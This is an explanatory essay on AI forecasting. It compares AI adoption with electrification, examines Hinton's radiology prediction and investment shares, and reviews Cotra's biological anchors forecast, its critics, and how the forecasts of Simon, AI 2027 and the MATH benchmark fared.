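Surveys of firms and workers give different adoption rates for AI, even over the same months. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys from late 2025, in which about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Part of the gap comes from differences in firm size. If an economy had 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500, and only the large firms used AI, then 10% of firms would use AI but 92% of workers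 would be at a firm that did. If 40% of the large firms' staff used it, 37% of all workers would be users. An adoption curve for AI measured in workers therefore can't be compared with one for electricity measured in factories.

### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

A technology can spread for years before it raises productivity. In 1990, many economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for output, and the economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed out that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. He noted that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after factories first used them.

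Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafts. This saved some fuel but left the machines where they were.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the whole factory. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that most owners delayed the change because their old factories still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper during the First World War, and in the 1920s firms invested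 heavily in new factories designed for it.

Productivity then rose quickly. For about three decades, American factories' output relative to the labour and capital they used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Electricity and higher wages both contributed to the growth in American factories' productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. British factories electrified later, catching up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, but their productivity grew by only about 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think that American schools and managers were better prepared for the new factories.

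AI would follow a similar course only if its main benefits come from redesigning work and existing arrangements make that redesign slow. Both conditions seem plausible. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot may save a few minutes per letter, much as a factory owner saved fuel by attaching an electric motor to an old shaft. Redesigning how the bank approves loans could save far more time, but it would have to change its records, its staff's duties and the rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

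Other differences could speed up AI adoption. A factory worker couldn't install an electric motor without the owner's agreement, but an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. AI might also do some of the redesign itself, by rewriting a firm's software or learning its procedures from old documents. The comparison with factories weakens the more of this redesign AI can do.

Current data don't show which course AI is on. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of work hours saved rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in spring 2026, or about a third of a percentage point a year. This is far smaller than the productivity growth of the 1920s. One would expect roughly this if firms were still adding AI to old ways of working, but also if AI weren't very useful. Comparing firms that have reorganised around AI with similar firms that haven't would be a better test.

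A slow start also doesn't guarantee a later surge. David and Wright used the history of electricity to argue that disappointment with computers in the 1990s was premature. But they rejected the prediction that a surge must come or would follow the same curve, because a surge would depend on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a broader forecast on histories like this one in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to reject the tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

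Their forecast separates AI progress into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with examples from programming in slides on the essay. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a coding assistant. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps of their own. Finally, people and organisations adapt, and software that people tailor to their own needs might become common. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't imply rapid progress in the last, and a model's test scores don't show whether anyone will find a product useful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they think existing institutions can keep AI under human control.

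The claim about speed is easier to defend than the claim about control. Average adoption across the economy is a poor guide to dangers that a few users can create. A criminal group could use AI for a damaging cyberattack while most firms were still deciding whether to buy it.

Critics reply that AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own development by doing AI research. How much this would speed up the economy depends on which stages it affects, from invention to adoption. Suppose that a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and 20 to spread through the economy, or 25 years in all. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls only to 20.5 years. If AI also halves the adoption time, the total falls to 10.5 years.

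The critics therefore need to show that AI can speed up adoption as well as research. New firms could build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older firms, without waiting for those firms to reorganise. If the new firms mostly needed software, this would be faster than building a new factory in the 1920s. It would be no faster for a hospital or a power station, which also needs buildings, equipment and permits.

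Recent evidence supports each side on different points. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the Census Bureau's nearly flat figures for AI use by firms and the small share of work hours that involve AI. In mid-2026, executives in seven countries told researchers that they expected little change over the next three years. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on how well the executives can predict what AI will be able to do by then.

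The critics can point out that the share of employed adults using AI at work each week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in under two years, without firms having to reorganise first. They can also cite Epoch AI's finding that AI capabilities grew faster after 2024. But that speed-up began with reasoning models, so it isn't direct evidence that AI has accelerated its own development. Stronger evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the growth rate of computing power stayed constant.

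### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern AI methods, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten (The New Republic). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

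Ten years later, radiologists are in demand. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports official projections that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

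Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists depended on his forecast that AI would read scans better than people do. It also assumed that hospitals would use the programs, that the programs would cover most of a radiologist's job, and that demand for scans wouldn't grow enough to make up for the time saved. Employment figures can show that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but they can't show whether it was the one about accuracy.

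An invented example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and the rest talking to doctors, performing procedures and teaching. If AI halves the reading time, the total work per scan falls by 30%. Hospitals then need fewer radiologists if the number of scans stays the same, but more if it grows by over 43%. Radiologists interviewed by CNN attributed the demand for their work to greater use of imaging and an ageing population.

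Hinton later said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. He still thinks the general direction was right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Some students took the advice seriously, and a doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

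AI's abilities are a reasonable guide to where people will try it first. Bick and colleagues found that researchers' estimates of how much AI could affect each occupation predicted well which workers adopted it, although managers used it more than predicted and office support staff used it less. To predict employment, forecasters also have to study the whole job and the demand for what it produces. Radiologists' experience offers little reassurance to workers whose entire job AI could do, because AI would then meet the extra demand.

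### Investment as a share of GDP

People also compare spending on AI with spending on railways, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Dollar amounts from different periods are hard to compare, even after adjusting for inflation, because economies have grown so much. Dividing spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, shows what share of the country's resources a project took.

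The forecaster still has to choose whether to compare spending in the peak year or over the whole project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over roughly four years, and Apollo cost about $25 billion over more than a decade. The table uses rounded figures for both and adds an invented AI programme that spends $200 billion, $400 billion and $600 billion in successive years, in a $30 trillion economy.

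| Project | Peak year, share of that year's GDP | Total cost, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4% | About 1% |
| Apollo | About 0.4% | About 3% |
| Invented AI programme | 2% | 4% |

Measured by spending in the peak year, Apollo and the Manhattan Project were equal in size, but Apollo was about three times as large measured by total spending. The AI programme is five times as large as Apollo by peak-year spending but only a third larger by total spending. Peak-year spending is the better measure of the strain on supplies of labour, materials and electricity. Total spending better shows how much a society was willing to spend on a goal, but AI's total will keep changing until the spending stops.

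Railways are a closer match for AI in one respect, because private investors paid for many of them and hoped to earn the money back. Railway construction took several per cent of Britain's GDP in a single year at the height of the 1840s boom. A fair comparison also has to account for how long the assets last. Railway track can carry trains for decades, while companies may replace AI chips after a few years, so the same spending on chips buys a much shorter period of use.

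Forecasters can't predict from these shares whether the investment will pay off. Many British railway shareholders lost money when the boom ended, but the lines they funded kept carrying passengers.

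## How the 2020 biological anchors forecast turned a comparison into a date

Ajeya Cotra also used projects such as the Manhattan Project to help estimate the largest share of a country's GDP that anyone would spend on training an AI model. Her 2020 forecast combined that limit with estimates of the computation in brains and evolution to reach a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were roughly right, but she greatly underestimated how fast training methods would improve.

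### The question Cotra asked

Cotra asked in which year an AI project could first get enough computation to train a "transformative model". According to Epoch AI, she meant a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She had to estimate how much computation training would take with 2020 methods and when a developer could afford it.

She focused on computation because she thought it was probably the main constraint. Researchers had proposed several successful methods decades before computers were fast enough to make them competitive. Computation is also easier to measure than data or ideas.

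Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a project even if it could afford the training run and had enough chips. She thought it understated the chance in the more distant future, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the main charts without the report.

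### Six estimates of the computation needed

Cotra made six estimates of the computation required and gave each a weight, her probability that it was the right one. Three use the same method and share a row in the table. The table takes its medians from Cotra and its weights from Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes a multiple of the computation a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
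| Neural network (three versions) | It produces a brain-sized model built like those of 2020 | 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁸ | 65% |
| Genome | It produces a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | It takes far more than the other rows suggest | | 10% |

The neural network anchors matter most, and they use biology only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. If built like the models of 2020, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

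Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a model with the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

Here *F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second, *P* is its number of parameters, *K* and α determine how many examples it needs, and *H* is the length of each example in subjective seconds. For a model that could master a new video game as quickly as a person, she used 10¹¹ for *F*, about 3 × 10⁹ for *P*, 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α. With these values, the model would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. If each lasted an hour, or 3,600 seconds, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

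### Effective horizon length

Cotra called *H* the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The next word may be enough when a model is learning to write grammatical sentences, but if it is learning to run a company, the results of a decision might take years to appear. Training computation rises in proportion to *H*, so a horizon of a day requires 24 times as much computation as a horizon of an hour.

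The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and it is the only difference between the three neural network anchors. The short version covers one second to 17 minutes, the medium version 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long version 12 days to 32 years. She gave the medium version the most weight, at 30%.

A long horizon may be needed because training may have to teach a model how to learn, an ability that natural selection acted on over generations lasting months or years. But a short horizon may be enough, because trainers can reward behaviour before its benefits arrive, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model may also do well enough without mastering the slow parts of a task. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, and its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

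If training mixes examples with short and long horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. If 80% of the examples have the shortest horizon, 80% of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on, the average is about 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

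Cotra's effective horizon length describes the feedback a model gets in training, so it differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a trained model can do. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the two as the same kind of quantity. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. That doesn't follow, because Cotra expected that some skills learned from short examples might carry over to longer tasks.

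### Projecting what developers could afford

Cotra then projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises:

- Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

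Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year, here 2020. Halving every 2.5 years is a 1.32-fold improvement per year, and doubling every two years is a 1.41-fold increase per year. If methods also improve 1.32-fold per year, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 per year after 2025.

Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Other summaries of the model differ slightly. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 46% by 2050, and Karnofsky puts the median at 2055.

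### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

A simple calculation gets close to Cotra's median without her computer model:

years = orders of magnitude still to go / log₁₀(growth in effective compute per year)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her forecasting model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The gap would close in about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual one.

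The next table repeats the division for each anchor, assuming constant growth from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. It includes the growth rate of 2.5 implied by Cotra's projections for the years after 2025.

| Anchor | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
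| Neural network, medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

An error in the computation required changes the date less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds every year. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date moves 2.5 years later in the slowest-growth column and one year later in the fastest. In the medium-horizon row, going from the slowest growth to the fastest brings the date forward by 18 years.

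The choice of anchor can matter just as much, since the dates in the slowest column span 32 years. But Cotra gave every anchor some weight, so the high and low ones partly cancel out. Alexander notes that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her results. A mistake in the growth rate would not be offset in this way, because Cotra used one main trend for each of its parts.

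### Two accounts of what happened

In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Alexander drew on Crox's work, but they give different growth rates.

| Account | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Years to close 12 orders, expected | Years to close 12 orders, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 22 | 12 |
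| Crox | About 2.5-fold | About 12-fold | 30 | 11 |

Alexander and Crox have similar figures for actual growth. Both assume that methods became about three times as efficient each year. Alexander multiplies this by 3.6 for growth in training compute, while Crox uses a figure between 4 and 5. Using one figure rather than the other changes the time needed by less than a year.

The figures for expected growth are further apart, probably because they describe different years. Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025 than afterward. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year for five years and 2.5-fold a year after that, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in about 28 years, or 2048. That is close to her median, whereas 3.6-fold growth throughout would give 2042. The lower rate therefore better explains why her date was so late. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual growth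 of training compute alone, so readers can easily confuse the two figures.

By Alexander's numbers, most of the error came from underestimating how fast methods would improve. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected methods to improve about 1.3-fold a year, so they must have expected training compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year. It actually grew 3.6-fold, partly because developers ran their training for longer, which both forecasters had ignored. Correcting only the growth in compute cuts the 22 years to 18, while correcting only the improvement in methods cuts them to 13.

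Using Epoch AI's growth rates in Davidson's model, Crox moved its date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He reached a date around 2030 by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which reduced the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He called this second change the more debatable of the two, and it rests on his own reading of a few tests and interviews. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives a date of 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers, which overstates the effect of the growth rates.

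### How a rate from image recognition entered the forecast

Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a newer program needed about 44 times less training computation to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

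Cotra then assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly for a transformative model than they had for image recognition. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, so many researchers could work directly on improving it. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed to measure. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving time for the required training compute to between two and three years, or an improvement of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

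A threefold improvement each year means that the requirement halves about every 8 months. Hernandez and Brown's halving time was twice that of the most advanced models, and Cotra's adjustment roughly doubled it again. Measured in halvings per year, about a third of her error came from the adjustment and two-thirds from relying on AlexNet, so she would have predicted much slower progress than occurred even without the adjustment.

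Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to differences in task difficulty. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on a hard task as on an easy one. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found many of the ways to reduce the computation it required. The most advanced language models left much more room for improvement. Both rates measured the computation needed to reach a fixed score, but the tasks differed in difficulty, so the rates were not directly comparable.

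Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist briefly criticised her reliance on a single study of image classifiers, but his main complaint was that the forecast depended on computer chips continuing to improve.

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used fixed values for inputs such as the improvement in methods. Giving each input a range would have helped only if the range extended beyond the values in her sources. The fastest halving time she cited was 13 months, which would have cut the 22 years to about 17, still well above the 13 years that the actual rate gives.

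### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, partly because of the 20-watt objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he also criticized the forecast for its resemblance to earlier ones and for how the model would have performed if used in the past.

Yudkowsky cited a rule he attributed to Charles Platt, that people always forecast advanced AI for thirty years after the date of the forecast. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that uncertain inputs, such as the improvement in methods, had let her arrive at a date that sounded reasonable. The pattern is a good reason to check the inputs, but it can't show that any of them is wrong. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030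 hasn't passed yet.

Yudkowsky's other criticism is that assuming methods double in efficiency every two to three years leads to absurd conclusions. At that rate, methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 by using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computation. By the same reasoning, 2006 methods should have produced a professional-level Go player with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used.

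These multiples are much larger at the faster rate of improvement. At threefold a year, matching AlphaGo with methods ten years older would take about 59,000 times as much computation. But Yudkowsky's point was that in 2006 more computation often didn't help at all. Neural networks with many layers failed to train, so nobody could improve results just by building bigger ones. In 2007 the leading team in a contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to put that effort into a single better one. A multiplier therefore can't describe the change to methods that could use extra computation.

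He also expected the estimates of required computation to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the requirement would halve at a steady rate, but he thought new approaches would use computation in different ways, which a steady rate couldn't represent.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the forecast, accepted most of the specific criticisms. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful because it sets a rough limit on how late transformative AI will arrive. If training a huge model by brute force would work, then once developers can afford to do it, someone will probably have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper route. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a late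 estimate, because finding a better method would only bring the real date forward.

This answers the objection that AI researchers will change their methods, but not Yudkowsky's doubt that the brute-force method would work at all. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size Cotra described, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, being able to afford the computation wouldn't be enough, and the date wouldn't be an upper limit.

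Karnofsky also disputed the thirty-year rule. He thought the trend in past forecasts wouldn't match it closely. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who had studied the same report expected transformative AI within 15 years. He added that resembling past forecasts is a problem only if those forecasts were bad, and he considered Moravec's quite good for a prediction made decades ahead. But he was judging Moravec's forecast against his own expectation of transformative AI around 2060, so this defence relies on another untested forecast.

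### What the evidence supports

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. The new date was 18 years away, and Alexander says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The thirty-year rule therefore doesn't describe recent forecasts. People who follow AI closely have changed their dates as evidence came in.

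Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error in the forecast's inputs but less successful in explaining it. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends in computation and efficiency, with no change of approach as large as Yudkowsky expected. The one clear break was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. AI systems have also gone far beyond GPT-3, which counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that the existing approach would soon stop improving. But developers have added new kinds of training to the design he had in mind, so this progress doesn't cleanly test his suspicion.

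His argument about the past still limits what forecasters can conclude. Multiplying computation by a gain in efficiency has worked reasonably well since 2020, a period when methods could use more computation. It would have failed in 2006, and it could fail in the future if current methods stop improving with more computation.

Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as an upper limit on the date has held up better than its median date, but it is also easier to satisfy, because transformative AI in either 2030 or 2045 would fit a limit of 2050. Cotra had treated her probabilities as a rough central estimate, so calling them a limit doesn't excuse the error in the growth rate.

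None of this tests the date itself, because transformative AI has not arrived. The faster growth rate shows that developers are approaching it faster than Cotra expected, but not how far they have left to go. Alexander thinks her anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is an impression, and he allows that she may have been lucky. His growth figures also rely partly on companies' plans for the next few years.

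Training runs up to 2025 have partly tested the lifetime anchor. If methods became three times as efficient each year after 2020, the largest of these runs, at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, were equivalent to more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, twice the anchor's median. No transformative AI followed, so forecasters should give less weight to low estimates of the compute required. This hardly changes the overall forecast, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight.

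The more heavily weighted anchors will soon be tested the same way if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. It would pass the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then, forecasters would have reason to give more weight to the higher anchors and to the possibility that none of them is enough. Growth might slow before 2031, since Crox expected training costs to become a serious constraint after about 2030.

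## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to judge Cotra's 2050 date, but her growth rates have already proved too low. Many other long-range AI forecasts can also be partly checked before their predicted dates arrive, by comparing some of the figures behind them with what has happened since.

### Scoring a forecast in parts

A forecast based on a comparison can fail in three places. First, the forecaster projects a measurable quantity, such as the speed of supercomputers, and may get it wrong. Second, the forecaster infers an ability from that quantity, perhaps by assuming that a computer as fast as a brain can do what a brain does. Third, the forecaster predicts an event and its date, which may depend on much else, such as whether anyone buys the system.

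A reader can find out which part of a forecast failed by putting the true value of the measured input into the forecaster's own calculation. If the result then matches what happened, the input was wrong. If it doesn't, the error is in the conversion or in a condition the forecaster left out. The 2010 date for human-level AI that Yudkowsky attributed to Moravec had a nearly correct input, but the conversion failed. Cotra's 2050 median had a poor input, and nobody has tested its conversion yet.

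A forecast can get the date right even if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task needs 1,000 times today's computing power and that this power grows tenfold every five years, so the task will take 15 years. If the task really needs a million times as much, and power grows tenfold every two and a half years, it will also take 15 years. The two errors cancel, but the forecaster would probably get the next date wrong.

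Scoring a forecast also requires wording precise enough to tell from the outcome whether it was right. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author later decided that this prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

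Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.

Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, and about a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the popular explanation that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala also had reason to expect poor accuracy, because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast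 AI decades ahead hardly ever do.

Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. That column marked 62 predictions as resting on "expert authority", the same number they had attributed to experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on their own authority on another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

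Armstrong then compared forecasters by what they did for a living, and Grace published his results.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions left after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries from the data. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though each group is small. The difference may come from who joins the field, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so it doesn't show which group knows more.

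Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had timelines much like those in the whole collection, so they suspected that recent predictions shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection bias in this argument. If two people in 1995 predicted AI in 10 years and in 40 years, only the first could have been wrong by 2012. Failed predictions will therefore include too many with short timelines, however people made the predictions.

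Comparing all the predictions made before 2000 with those made afterwards avoids this bias, and AI Impacts found that the two sets had similar distributions. If forecasters in both periods thought AI was about the same number of years away, they may not have learned much from the years in between. But this evidence is weak, because some reasonable starting beliefs lead to the same expected wait however long people have already waited. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also notes that the wide spread of predicted dates proves many individual predictions wrong but doesn't show that the predictions are uninformative as a group.

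### Forecasts that were too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would come to handle as wide a range of problems as humans do. He expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, forty years after the forecast.

Simon's most quoted forecast, which people usually date to 1965, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960 and notes that Simon went on to say people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon was forecasting what machines could do and didn't expect them to take every job. The forecast still failed, because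 no machine of 1980 or 1985 came close to that range of work.

Simon's evidence was sound, since it came from real programs, but he wrongly assumed that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Many early programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten choices at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 sequences and a twelve-step problem has a trillion, so a program that solves the first in a moment can be useless on the second.

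Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of his day in a 1965 report. Five decades later, Muehlhauser judged these criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he wasn't sure they would have persuaded him at the time. In 2012 Dreyfus went further and argued that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. The first-step fallacy doesn't support that conclusion, because some early successes do lead to the final goal. To find out which ones do, researchers have to test whether a method keeps working as problems get longer and more varied.

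*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by a much smaller margin. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far surpassing people, by about the end of that year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues checked their numerical predictions for 2025. They measured the pace of progress by dividing the actual change by the change they had predicted. If they had predicted that a score would rise by 20 points and it rose by 13, the pace would be 65%.

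That was roughly their overall result. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They preferred to average over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which gives that subject heavy weight in the other average. The forecast put superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029.

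Later in 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some older predictions from the count, so part of the increase may come from scoring a different set. They also revised their own forecasts in both directions. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers slipped to late 2029 during 2025, and in April 2026 he brought his forecast forward by about a year and a half.

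FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the original timeline, found the scenario's events uncomfortably close to reality but admitted that a story is hard to score. In the scenario, the leading AI company sidelines or fires individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. FutureSearch compared this with the US government's attempt in early 2026 to bar Anthropic from federal contracts. Readers could disagree about whether that counts as a success for the scenario, because the attempt targeted a whole company, came a year early and was made for different reasons. The pace figure avoids this problem, but it covers only the scenario's inputs, so it can't show whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year.

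### Forecasts that were too late

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of how AI would perform on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, of which the best model then solved 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. By June 2022 the best score was already 50.3%, about three years ahead of the forecast. The same forecasters expected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, to rise from 44% to 57%, but the best score reached 68%.

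"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecast that extended that trend would have been far too low within a year.

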